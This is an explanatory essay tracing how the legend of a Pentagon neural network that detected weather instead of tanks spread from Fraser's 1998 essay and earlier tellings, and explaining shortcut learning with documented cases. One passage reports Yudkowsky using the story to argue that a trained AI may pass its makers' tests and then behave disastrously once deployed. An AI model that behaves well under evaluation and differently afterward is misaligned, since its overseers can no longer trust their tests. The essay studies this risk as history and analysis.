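# Neil Fraser's "Neural Network Follies" and the legend of the neural network that looked for tanks

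## Fraser's 1998 essay and the texts that copied it

*Neural Network Follies* is a short 1998 web essay by the programmer Neil Fraser. He tells the story of a neural network, a computer program that learns from examples, which the Pentagon trained in the 1980s to find tanks in photographs. In his account, the network made no mistakes in the laboratory but failed on new photographs because it had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

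People had been telling versions of this "tank story" for years before Fraser wrote his down, and nobody has found a first-hand report of the project. It has still become one of the best-known cautionary tales in computing. Lecturers and textbook writers use it to explain how machine learning goes wrong. Writers on the risks of advanced AI use it to argue that a system can pass its makers' tests and still have learned the wrong thing.

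Fraser is a software engineer who later worked at Google, where his work included the collaboration algorithms of Google Docs. He also created Blockly, a toolkit for programming with visual blocks. He claims no part in the tank project and names no source for the story, so his essay is evidence of how people told it in 1998 but hardly any evidence of what happened in the 1980s. The essay matters mainly because later writers copied it and other people then copied some of them.

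### The story as Fraser tells it

In the story, the project aimed to make American tanks harder to attack. Engineers would fit each tank with a digital camera and a computer that would scan the surroundings and warn the crew of threats such as an enemy tank behind a tree. Computers were generally bad at interpreting images, so the team turned to a neural network.

A neural network consists of many simple connected units, called neurons by analogy with the brain. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. The network takes in the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit adds up the weighted numbers it receives and passes on a result, and the network's final output is a number that stands for "tank" or "no tank". That output depends on the weights, which are set through training, without a programmer writing a rule for recognising tanks.

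In Fraser's telling, the researchers took 100 photographs of tanks hiding behind trees and 100 of trees with no tanks. They locked half of each group in a vault and scanned the other half into a mainframe. The 100 scanned photographs were the training set, the labelled examples used to adjust the network's weights. The network received them one at a time and gave an answer for each, at first randomly. The researchers marked each answer right or wrong, and the weights changed in response until the network got every photograph in the set right.

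Fraser writes that after a wrong answer the network "would randomly change the weightings" until the answer came out right. Engineers do not normally train networks like this. A network that takes in photographs can easily have thousands of weights, so a random change is much more likely to do harm than good, and a change that happens to fix one photograph may spoil the answers for the others. In the usual method the program first computes an error, L, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. It then works out, for each weight w, how steeply the error would rise or fall if that weight went up a little, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

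w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step and ∂L/∂w is the slope of the error with respect to that weight. Usually only the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Fraser was writing for a general audience, and the slip doesn't affect his story, but it is a reason not to treat the essay as a technical account.

A network with enough weights can score perfectly on its training set by memorising each photograph, without learning to recognise tanks. Engineers call this overfitting, and an overfitted network performs worse on photographs outside the training set. The standard check is a held-out test, which uses examples collected along with the training set but kept out of training. The scientists had kept 100 photographs in the vault for this test, and the network classified all of them correctly.

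The network's perfect score on the second 100 photographs is strong evidence against memorisation. A network that had only memorised the first 100 would have had to guess on the rest, and the chance of guessing 100 yes-or-no questions correctly is one in 2^100, or roughly one in 10^30. But both halves came from the same collection, so the test could not expose a rule that worked on all 200 photographs for a reason unconnected with tanks.

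The Pentagon was pleased but slightly suspicious, so it ordered another set of photographs, half with tanks and half without. This time the results were random. Nobody could explain them for a long time, until someone noticed that all the original 200 photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days. The military had spent millions of dollars on a machine that sorted the photographs by the colour of the sky.

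Fraser closes by saying that the story "might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter", because he thinks it perfectly illustrates the biggest problem with neural networks. Whether it is true doesn't matter if the aim is to explain what a certain kind of failure would look like, but an invented case cannot show that the failure happens, or how often. Readers usually take a story about the Pentagon as a report of something that happened.

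He also claims that any automatically trained network with "more than a few dozen neurons" is "virtually impossible to analyze and understand", so nobody can tell whether it has memorised its inputs or is cheating in some other way. He adds that investors are wary of trusting their money to such systems, however well the systems seem to predict the stock market. He gives no argument for the figure of a few dozen, and researchers have since developed ways of examining much larger networks. His own story also fits the claim badly. The scientists learned from the vault test that the network had not merely memorised its photographs, and the Pentagon's new set exposed the cheating. Someone found the cause by looking at the pictures, without analysing any neurons.

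### The textbook and the survey paper

Five years later the story appeared in a university textbook, *The Essentials of Computer Organization and Architecture*, by Null and Lobur. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has collected more than twenty versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, quotes their passage at length and locates it in both the first edition (2003) and the third (2014). Side by side with the essay it looks like this:

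| Detail | Fraser (1998) | Null and Lobur (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 of "tanks hiding behind trees", 100 of trees alone | 100 of "tanks hiding behind trees and in bushes", 100 of ordinary landscape |
| Photographs in reserve | Half of each group, in a vault | Fifty of each group, "secret" |
| The Pentagon's mood | "a little bit suspicious" | "natural suspicion" |
| Results on new photographs | "completely random" | "quite random" |
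| Weather | Tanks on a cloudy day | Tanks on a cloudy day |
| The joke | "the proud owner of a multi-million dollar mainframe computer" | "the proud owner of a very expensive neural net" |
| The moral | "the biggest problem behind neural networks" | "the biggest issue with neural networks" |
| Size beyond which nobody can understand a network | "more than a few dozen neurons" | "more than 10 to 20 neurons" |

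The two texts also follow nearly the same order, and both end with a remark about people who hesitate to trust what nobody understands. Null and Lobur name no source in the passage, so it is an inference that they drew on Fraser, but a strong one. Writers who had separately read about a real project might well agree on the number of photographs, but they would be unlikely to make the same joke.

The weather in the story also suggests that the textbook copied Fraser. In the pre-1998 versions that Branwen quotes, the tanks are in sunshine whenever the writer mentions the weather, and none includes 200 photographs or a proud owner. Fraser's version is the earliest in the collection with the tanks under cloud. He and the textbook could both have drawn on a lost text, perhaps a lecture handout, but nobody has produced one.

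Null and Lobur corrected Fraser on one point by placing the randomness in the starting weights, which the network then adjusts after each error. But they made other parts of his account worse. They reduced his few dozen neurons to 10 or 20 and changed "virtually impossible" to "impossible", again without evidence.

They also introduced the story by describing their own design, in which each output of the network indicates whether one particular pixel belongs to a tank. They then said that the US military had run a project "exactly like the one we just described". A network of that design could not have succeeded by detecting the weather, because the colour of the sky doesn't indicate which pixels show the tank.

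The most serious change is the loss of Fraser's doubt. He wrote that the story might be apocryphal, but students read that the military conducted the research. The doubt would have been easy to keep. David Gerhard told a short version of the story, involving the Pentagon and tanks under cloudy skies, in a November 2003 technical report on measuring musical pitch, which Branwen also quotes. Gerhard called the story "probably apocryphal" and said that many different versions were online.

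In *The Future of Neural Networks* (2012), Lakra, Prasad and Ramakrishna survey research on machines that imitate the brain. Near the end, they warn that overconfidence in neural networks can lead to costly mistakes. Their only example is the Pentagon tank story. They cite Fraser's essay by title, at an old address at Carleton University in Canada, and copy three consecutive sentences from it word for word without quotation marks, including the remark that computers are "really good at doing repetitive tasks without taking a break".

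Here the original is named, so a reader can compare the two texts and see that the copy is unfaithful. Lakra and colleagues omit both Fraser's warning that the story may be apocryphal and the decade in which he sets it. In Fraser's essay, the Pentagon commissioned the new photographs itself, but Lakra and colleagues make them an independent set "from another source". They also reverse the weather, putting the tanks in the sun and the empty woods under cloud.

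That could be a slip, or one of the three may have remembered another version, since the older tellings do put the tanks in sunshine. The lesson is the same whether the tanks were photographed in sun or under cloud, so this kind of mistake is easy to make and hard to notice. Readers also can't rely much on citations in this literature, since the essay the three cite contradicts them on a central detail and casts doubt on the whole episode.

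### Yudkowsky's footnote

The most influential borrower was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI with support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He tells the tank story in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. He uses the story to argue that an AI whose goals come from training on examples might behave well during development and disastrously afterwards.

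In the main text he tells the story without a caveat, though he opens it with "Once upon a time". In a footnote he writes that the story is famous and often cited as fact, but that it "may be apocryphal" and he could not find a first-hand report. For what he calls unreferenced reports, he cites a tutorial by Crochat and Franklin (2000) and Fraser's essay, which was by then on Fraser's own website. The Korean translation on the institute's site, *전세계적 위험에 인공지능이 미칠 수 있는 긍정적•부정적 영향*, has the same footnote with both references.

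Yudkowsky clearly based his version on Fraser's, not on Crochat and Franklin's. Crochat and Franklin wrote a tutorial for a neural network programming library, and in the passage that Branwen quotes they describe a US Army classifier that saw Soviet tanks on a bright sunny day and American tanks on a cloudy one. They don't say how many photographs there were or mention a second test. Yudkowsky and Fraser both describe 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 100 of forest, with half of each in the training set. In both versions, the network scores perfectly on the other half but does no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, and the tanks were photographed under cloud.

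Yudkowsky shortened and rewrote the story. He dropped the cameras on American tanks, and in his version the Army wants to detect enemy tanks. He also dropped the vault, the mainframe and the joke about the proud owner. He replaced Fraser's random changes with "standard techniques for supervised learning", which means training on examples labelled with the correct answers. Fraser's worry about memorisation became the possibility that the network had learned 100 special cases that would not carry over to any new photograph.

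The chapter's version is therefore the better explanation of a held-out test and what it can miss. It also reads more like an account of a real experiment, because it leaves out the details that sounded like a tall tale.

Other people then reprinted this version more or less whole. Yudkowsky's page for the chapter allows anyone to copy the text if they credit him and change nothing. *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes the story from the chapter and calls it a parable. Branwen notes that Henderson and Rothe quoted it in 2017 to explain why they had built Picasso, a program that shows which parts of an image influence a network's answer.

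Jeff Kaufman began his blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) with the two paragraphs about the tanks from Yudkowsky's chapter, without their footnote, and asked whether the story was true or someone had made it up to illustrate a point. He searched for its origin and found "a 1998 version", set in the 1980s, whose writer acknowledged that the story might be apocryphal. This is evidently Fraser's essay. Yudkowsky had already named Fraser's page and raised the same doubt in the footnote that Kaufman left out.

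The textbook, the survey paper, Yudkowsky's chapter and Kaufman's blog very probably all copied the story from the same web essay, though a reader could reasonably take them for independent accounts. Such retellings, however many there are, add no evidence that the project existed.

Yudkowsky seems to have seen the problem with putting a caveat in a footnote. When he retold the story in a blog post on 24 August 2008, which Branwen reproduces, he put the caveat in his first sentence, where anyone copying the story from the beginning would copy it too. He said that he had seen several versions, sometimes cited as fact, and had never tracked down an original source.

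### In the press

Journalists also picked up the story. Defense One's 2008 article *Neural nets find niche* describes how American defence agencies had lost interest in neural networks after the enthusiasm of the 1990s. Leonid Perlovsky, a physicist at the Air Force Research Laboratory, still worked on them but avoided the term when he discussed funding. According to the article, sceptics who wanted to keep budgets down pointed to past failures. The article then tells the tank story, which "almost everyone" in the field had heard. The writer allows that it "might be apocryphal", which makes it odd support for a point about real budgets. Those words, the colour of the sky and the tanks under cloud all match Fraser, though in a version this short the resemblance proves little.

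Not every later telling descends from Fraser. The most recent one in Branwen's collection is in a *New York Times* article of 9 October 2017 by Heather Murphy, about a Stanford study that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Tomaso Poggio, who directed a centre for research on brains and machines at MIT, told her the tank story as a warning that a program may be picking up patterns its designers did not intend. Murphy calls the story "a classic parable" but tells it as something the Army did. In this version, the Army trains the program to distinguish American tanks from Russian ones, and it does so with complete accuracy. Analysts then realise that the American tanks were in sunshine and the Russian ones under cloud.

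## The search for the story's origin

Fraser set the tank story in the 1980s, but other writers had published it at least six years before his essay. The earliest of them set it in the first days of neural network research, which would mean around 1960.

### Versions older than Fraser's

In September 1994 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira told the story to readers of RISKS, an online digest about the dangers of computing. In his version, which *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces, a defence contractor trained a network that could spot even camouflaged tanks in vegetation. When the client supplied its own images, the network did no better than chance. An "embarrassing investigation" found that the tank images in both the training and test sets differed from the rest in average brightness. This version already contains most of Fraser's plot. Pereira asked whether anyone knew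 if it had really happened or was just "urban folklore", and Branwen records no answer.

Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell had told the story without such doubt that April, in a tutorial on using neural networks to analyse chemical samples. They presented it as an excellent example of an unrepresentative training set and credited *Horizon*, a BBC science programme, which had discussed it "some time ago". Hugh Cartwright repeated their account, including the credit to *Horizon*, in a book on data analysis in 2000.

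The oldest printed version in Branwen's collection is by Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, and his brother Stuart. In their 1992 essay *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, the Army trains a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, on pictures of woods with and without partly hidden tanks. The perceptron passes a test on pictures held back from training. The researchers then take more pictures in the same woods, "just to make sure", and it fails. Someone notices that in the original pictures the tanks were in sunshine and the empty woods were under cloud, so the perceptron had learned to recognise shadows. The brothers concluded that a network must share a great deal with a human brain, even its socialisation, to generalise as people do.

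They introduced the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus told it again that year in his book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, in nearly the same words, but *Detecting Tanks* points out that he dropped "the legend of". He also added that the Army took the tank pictures "on a later day", which makes the difference in weather easier to believe. The book is a revision of one he published in 1972, which does not include the story. As a critic of perceptrons, he would have had good reason to use it, so he probably hadn't heard it by then.

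The fourth episode of the BBC series *The Machine That Changed the World*, broadcast on 8 November 1991, included a similar story. Branwen takes this as a sign that Dreyfus was already telling it in 1990 or 1991. Goodacre and his colleagues may have been thinking of this broadcast and misremembered the programme, but that is a guess.

The only evidence that the story was circulating before Dreyfus told it in public comes from people's recollections. One of Branwen's readers recalled hearing it from a lecturer on a master's course in 1990. Chris Brew said in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984 "with pigeons instead of neural nets".

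### Looking for a source

In 2011, commenters on the LessWrong post that had quoted Yudkowsky's version tried to trace the story's origin. One suggested a November 1993 report on military images collected at Fort Carson, but doubted that it was the real source. Kaufman later pointed out that the report can't be the origin, because the Dreyfuses had published the story in 1992.

Kaufman's 2015 post gave three reasons to think someone had made the story up. Even the earliest tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he thought the events could have been only five or ten years old in 1992. The story also lets people feel superior to the experts of the day, which is suspicious because they were experts. Finally, many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody had come forward to set the record straight.

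He withdrew part of the first reason in October 2017, after a commenter found a 1964 paper on recognition systems by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, which showed that researchers had been working on the problem much earlier than he had thought. The Dreyfuses had already placed the events in "the early days of the perceptron", in the passage he quoted. After thirty years, a storyteller's uncertainty is weak evidence that nothing happened. The third reason was also weaker than it looked, because the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had said in 2013 that the story came from him.

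Branwen began looking for the story's origin in 2011. For more than five years he and several others found only secondary sources citing one another, and he came to believe that the story was an urban legend.

When writers give a source for the tank story at all, it is a fairly recent one such as Dreyfus, and the story can't be traced any further back. Branwen compares this with another popular tale, that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That tale is badly distorted, but it can be traced to a 1955 proposal for "a 2 month, 10 man study of artificial intelligence". Nobody has found a comparable document for the tank story.

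Even Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, told the tank story without giving a source. In a talk recorded in 2011, he first described a friend in Italy who had trained a perceptron to tell Bach's chorales from those of music students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that the notes in one bottom corner were enough to tell them apart, which his friend checked and confirmed. He then said that a similar thing had happened with camouflaged tanks at "one of our research institutions", but he didn't name the institution, the researchers or the year. He was apparently repeating the tank story from hearsay, although he had seen the evidence for the music story himself.

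Branwen also argues that almost every detail of the story changes from one telling to the next. Besides the Dreyfuses and Minsky, his collection includes a 2002 computer science lecture at Rice University, N. Katherine Hayles's 2006 essay *Computing the Human* and Blay Whitby's *Artificial Intelligence: A Beginner's Guide* (2012).

| Version | The pictures | What the machine learned | How the mistake came to light |
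|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) | Woods with and without partly hidden tanks | Shadows, which appear only in sunshine | New pictures of the same woods |
| Rice lecture (2002) | Friendly and enemy tanks, for use in the Gulf War | Sharp pictures under blue sky against fuzzy spy photographs | Unmanned tanks fired at everything or at nothing |
| Hayles (2006) | Real tanks and plywood copies | Clouds | A new set with both kinds in one landscape |
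| Minsky (2011) | Forest with and without camouflaged tanks | Total light, after a difference in developing the two films | Researchers noticed within a few hours |
| Whitby (2012) | A firing range with tanks in the morning, empty in the afternoon | The angle of the shadows | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the tank completely |

These versions can't all be accurate accounts of one project. But people also garble true stories when they pass them on by word of mouth, as Branwen's own Dartmouth example shows. The variation is therefore good evidence that the tellers weren't working from a document, but much weaker evidence that the project never existed. Branwen also points out that the story has a moral, a respected institution and a comic ending, like most urban legends. These features help explain why it spread, but true stories can have them too, so the missing source is a stronger argument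 that the project never existed.

### Fredkin's question

Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky on 26 February 2013, in an email that Branwen reproduces. Fredkin said that about half a century earlier he had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin recalled standing up at the end and saying that the picture with the tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

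If Fredkin remembered correctly, the photographs had a real confound, and he saw it himself. But he only suggested that the net had learned it. He doesn't mention a second set of pictures, a failed test or a disappointed Army, the parts that turn a question at a conference into the tank story. Branwen reasons that Fredkin was so well connected in a small field that he would have heard if anyone had proved him right, and would have said so in the email.

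Branwen finds the setting plausible because in the early 1960s Fredkin was running a Los Angeles company, Information International, that did imaging work for military customers. Fredkin's email also matches the Dreyfuses' and Goodacre's versions in putting the tanks in sunshine, whereas Yudkowsky had published the story with the tanks under cloud. So Fredkin was not simply repeating Yudkowsky's version, though in fifty years he could have come across one of the other versions.

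Minsky also said that the machine had measured the total light, but his version may not be independent support. He and Fredkin were colleagues at MIT for years, and he could have heard the story from Fredkin.

### The tank research at Philco

Branwen thinks the speaker was probably describing work by Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford, an electronics company. Kanal recalled this work in a 1991 foreword. In 1962 and 1963 his group designed a classifier from threshold units, which turn on if the weighted sum of their inputs is high enough. Units in the first layer took input from small, overlapping parts of the photograph, and two further layers combined their outputs. Kanal and Randall published the design in 1964 as *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*.

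The group later explained the reasons for such a design in a 1968 paper by T. J. Harley, Kanal and Randall, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). They wanted a machine that would sort through aerial reconnaissance photographs and pass on only those worth a human's attention. At a resolution of one foot, a target such as an armoured vehicle covers about 12 by 25 picture elements, or 300. A rule that adds up weighted inputs needs 300 weights for that area, and a rule that also uses pairs of elements needs close to 45,000. The group had few photographs of enemy equipment to estimate so many weights from, so in their worked example they divided the area into 27 overlapping blocks of 30 elements, designed a small rule for each block, and fed the 27 answers into a final rule.

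They also insisted on test photographs that had played no part in the design, and calculated how many they would need. A machine that finds only 95 per cent of targets has a chance of 0.95^59, or just under 5 per cent, of finding 59 in a row, so 59 successes without a miss would give reasonable confidence that the machine was better than that. They added that experimental results of "90, 95, or even 99.9 percent" often showed that a technique was no use for the real problem. They were less gullible than the researchers in the tank story, although their test photographs could still have shared a flaw with the rest, as those in Fraser's version did.

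More directly relevant is how the group prepared its images. In a 1962 report that Branwen quotes, Harley, Kanal and three colleagues discussed the Laplacian, an operation that picks out abrupt changes in brightness. In its simplest digital form it replaces the brightness f of each pixel with the sum of its four neighbours minus four times its own value:

∇²f(x, y) = f(x+1, y) + f(x−1, y) + f(x, y+1) + f(x, y−1) − 4f(x, y)

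If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, c, the four neighbours add 4c, the last term subtracts 4c, and the result stays the same. In an even patch of ground the result is zero, however bright the ground is. Large values appear only at edges, such as the outline of a tank. The 1962 report therefore states that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale", and the 1964 paper used it to turn the photographs into pure black and white.

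Fredkin suspected that the classifier had measured average brightness, which could hardly have worked on such images. But sunshine also increases contrast, which makes the Laplacian's values larger, and casts shadows, which add edges. Using the Laplacian therefore largely answers Fredkin's objection but does little to rule out the Dreyfuses' version, in which the network learned shadows.

Branwen adds that the number of images in the 1964 paper matches the tank story, but that Kanal and Randall mention no failure and no later trial that could have exposed one. The photographs also seem to have been taken from too low an altitude to show clouds, and the lighting looks similar throughout. In the body of his page, Branwen writes only that it isn't clear to him that the system could have learned overall brightness, and he calls the paper's description of the Laplacian step "somewhat opaque".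 He therefore overstates the case in his introduction, where he says that the researchers "correctly constructed their training dataset" and so could not have had the problem.

Kanal remembered the project as a success. According to his 1991 foreword, the method worked well enough on tanks in aerial photographs that the Army agency paying for it classified the final reports, although the project had been open. The agency then gave the money it had promised his group to another group, which was working on optical methods.

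### From a question to a legend

Branwen joins these pieces into a history with seven steps:

1. Some time between 1960 and 1963, Kanal and Randall present early results on small aerial photographs of tanks, with Fredkin in the audience.
2. Fredkin asks whether the machine has learned brightness instead of shapes.
3. Neither he nor the speakers can settle the question on the spot.
4. Someone repeats it as a good example of a flaw in neural network research, and in the retelling the possible flaw becomes an actual one.
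5. The Army classifies the work and moves the money elsewhere, so nobody publishes anything to contradict the rumour.
6. Storytellers fill the gaps by inventing a reason for the difference in brightness and a way for the researchers to discover it.
7. One version reaches Dreyfus, who puts it into print and makes it famous.

Kanal vouched for the classification and the loss of funding, and Fredkin vouched for the question. Dreyfus's versions are in print. The fourth and sixth steps are conjecture, but plausible, since later storytellers did invent details. The first step is the weakest, and the rest depend on it, because no document shows that Fredkin ever heard Kanal or Randall speak.

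Kanal and Randall presented "Target Detection in Aerial Photography", which the 1968 paper cites, on 26 August 1964 at WESCON, a large electronics convention. The convention was held in Los Angeles from 25 to 28 August, according to the title page of its technical papers, WESCON (1964). The talk took place 48 years and six months before Fredkin's email, which is close enough to "about half a century". WESCON is a better candidate than Caltech or the RAND Corporation, which Branwen's page suggests with a question mark, because there is a record of a talk there on the right subject by the right people. Still, WESCON came to Los Angeles in every even-numbered year, according to GRID (1964), the local engineers' magazine, and other people spoke about target recognition in those years.

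If this was the meeting, the third step, where Branwen wonders whether Fredkin's question led the group to publish its black-and-white results, needs changing. By August 1964 the group had known for about two years that the Laplacian removes absolute brightness, and a speaker could have told Fredkin this immediately.

Two details in the email don't fit Philco. Fredkin said the difference in weather was obvious from the pictures, but Branwen finds the lighting in Philco's photographs much the same throughout. If both are right, Fredkin saw somebody else's photographs, or ones that Kanal and Randall left out of their paper. Fredkin also remembered a "random net", a phrase used for machines such as the perceptron, whose builders wired many of the connections at random and then trained the weights by repeated correction. Kanal's group calculated its weights statistically, and in 1968 it argued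 that "learning machines" had no advantage for this task. An audience might have missed this difference, and Fredkin, recalling a talk from fifty years before, might easily have confused the two methods.

Other groups were closer to Fredkin's description. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) summarises briefings that American intelligence staff attended in March 1963 on two learning machines, the Perceptron and Conflex I. The Perceptron's developers had been working on it since 1958 and had tried it on photo interpretation. Conflex I, which began with an Air Force contract, was only a few months old, and its makers had also applied it to photographs. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966) describes a later project that used a computer simulation of Conflex to separate aircraft, bridges, road junctions and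 "tanks" from various backgrounds. The "tanks" may not have been armoured vehicles, since most of the images showed civilian objects. Harley, Kanal and Randall remarked that oil tanks were a favourite subject for such experiments because they look the same from every direction.

Branwen rejects the possibility that another military project was the real origin, because after half a century he would expect to find reports and spin-offs. Yet the CIA released both of these documents in 2005. Neither contains the tank story, but they show that Philco was not the only group whose work could have prompted Fredkin's question.

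The argument from silence is weak for Philco too. Any Army trial that went wrong would probably have been in the final reports, which the Army classified. Kanal said the Army classified them because the method worked, but he was describing his own invention, and an Army agency that had lost faith in a method might also have moved its money elsewhere. Nothing suggests that this happened, but we can't rule it out from the published papers, which omit the classified results.

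## How a classifier passes its test for the wrong reason

We may never find out what happened to the tank photographs of the 1960s, but real systems do make the kind of mistake the story describes, and simple arithmetic shows how badly they can fail as a result.

In Fraser's version, the rule "a dark picture means a tank" fits all 200 of the original photographs, including those kept in the vault for testing. The network's perfect score on the test photographs therefore ruled out luck and overfitting, but it could still have been detecting the weather instead of tanks.

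The weather is a confound here, a feature that varies together with the label in the collected data but is not what the label means. A rule based on a confound is a shortcut if it scores well on the collected data and fails elsewhere. How badly this one fails depends on a single number. Let p be the share of new photographs that pair weather and label as the original set did, with tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine. The rule is right about exactly those photographs and wrong about all the others, so

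accuracy = p

A network that sorts photographs only by weather, labeling cloudy ones as tanks and sunny ones as empty woods, gets every photograph in the original set right. If half the new photographs show tanks and the weather is unrelated to whether a tank is present, it gets about half of them right, which is the "completely random" result in Fraser's essay. If the Pentagon had photographed tanks only in sunshine and empty woods only under cloud, the network would have been wrong every time.

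| What the network learned | The 100 training photographs | The 100 in the vault | New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each training photograph by heart | 100% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Dark means tank | 100% | 100% | About 50% |
| What a tank looks like | 100% | 100% | Close to 100% |

Testing on the held-out photographs in the vault reveals overfitting, but only the new photographs reveal dataset bias, a systematic difference between the collected data and the conditions in which people will use the system. Branwen points out that many tellers confuse the two, and that in some versions the network already fails on held-out photographs, which would be overfitting. The two problems need different remedies. Thousands more photographs from the same two days would have fixed overfitting but not the dataset bias, whereas ten photographs of empty woods under cloud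 would have exposed the shortcut, since the network would have labelled all ten "tank".

Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, produced almost exactly this failure in a small experiment. They trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical white stripes on a black background in 32-by-32-pixel images. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, they made every pixel 0.01 brighter in the vertical images and 0.01 darker in the horizontal ones. People can't see the difference, but it adds up over 1,024 pixels. A stripe three pixels wide contains 96 white pixels, so the pixel values sum to 96 + 10.24 = 106.24 in a vertical image and 96 − 10.24 = 85.76 in a horizontal one.

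After training on 60 images, the network correctly classified all 1,000 test images with nearly the same shading. On another 1,000, in which the horizontal images were brighter, it got every answer wrong, as the formula predicts for p = 0. With fainter shading, it scored 98.5 and 0.6 per cent on the two tests respectively, so it had learned something close to total brightness. A network can evidently make the mistake in the story when someone arranges the data to cause it, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would happen to a competent team by accident.

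### Brightness and the modern image network

Branwen thinks it unlikely, for several reasons that he gives in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. One is that programs usually standardise the pixels before training:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, μ is an average and σ measures how widely the values vary. If the program computes μ separately for each photograph, every photograph ends up with an average of zero, and the network can't use overall brightness. But many programs use one μ for a whole collection, which leaves dark photographs darker than bright ones. The protection therefore depends on how the program computes μ, which Branwen doesn't discuss.

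Engineers also train on copies of each photograph that they crop, flip, brighten or darken at random. When the same tank appears in both bright and dark copies, brightness is less useful for classifying it. Most of the image networks Branwen has in mind are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, which suits them to finding edges and shapes. A team with only a few hundred photographs would normally start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and then adjust it. Such a network already tends strongly to respond to shapes.

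Finally, Branwen expects that someone would notice if a network had learned only brightness. Engineers often make a saliency map, an image showing which pixels most affect the network's answer, and for this network the map would not highlight the tank in particular. An army would next want to locate the tank in the picture, which the network could not do.

These, like Philco's Laplacian, are good reasons to doubt a failure based on average brightness, but weaker reasons to doubt one based on shadows, as in the Dreyfuses' version. A convolutional network could detect shadows well, and shadows survive flipping, brightening and most cropping.

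Henderson and Rothe (2017) asked in *Picasso* whether their visualisation program could have helped the Army researchers. They gave VGG16, a general-purpose image classifier, a photograph of a tank and covered one part of the picture after another. The network still classified the picture as a tank when parts of the sky were covered, but its confidence fell sharply when parts of the treads were covered. They also made a saliency map, which shows how strongly the "tank" score responds to a small change in each pixel. Most of the brightest points on the map lay on the tank.

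The test shows that the treads mattered to this network's answer for this photograph. But nobody had trained VGG16 on a collection in which every tank was under cloud, so the result can't show what such training would have done. The evidence about the sky is also weaker than the evidence about the treads, because a network that had learned to recognise cloud could still find it in the rest of the sky when one patch was missing.

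A broader comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), which Branwen mentions, partly supports him. In it, an older method recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs, while a convolutional network relied on the horses themselves. But the same network may have been recognising aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

### Insects and X-rays

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues published one of the best-known modern examples, a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. As Branwen points out, they made it bad on purpose, to test whether people would notice the fault once they saw which parts of the picture had influenced the answer. Almost all of them did. By the following year, a writer was presenting the classifier as a network that had gone wrong by accident.

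Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, made this mistake by accident, and Branwen quotes his first-hand account. The tank story has no such account. Dietterich's team was training a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and students photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in different patterns on different days, so the bubbles varied with the class. The classifier's results were "surprisingly good", but a saliency map showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

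Dietterich advises randomising the order even when you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, the bubbles would have carried no information about the class. A classifier that relied on them would then have failed the held-out test, because it would have been right only about once in 54 attempts.

Dietterich gives no scores, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) report many in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share showing pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 per cent in Indiana.

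Zech and colleagues scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would still score well, because about 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the X-rays without pneumonia came from the NIH. If ties count as half, the rule's AUC is the average of those two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set.

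A network can use this rule only if it can tell the hospitals apart, so the researchers trained one to do that. It correctly identified the source of 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai.

A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new patients from the two combined. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within the NIH alone, since identifying the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one. In Indiana it scored 0.815. To find out whether the unequal pneumonia rates were the cause, the team drew new samples of 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's score rose at the original hospitals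 but not in Indiana.

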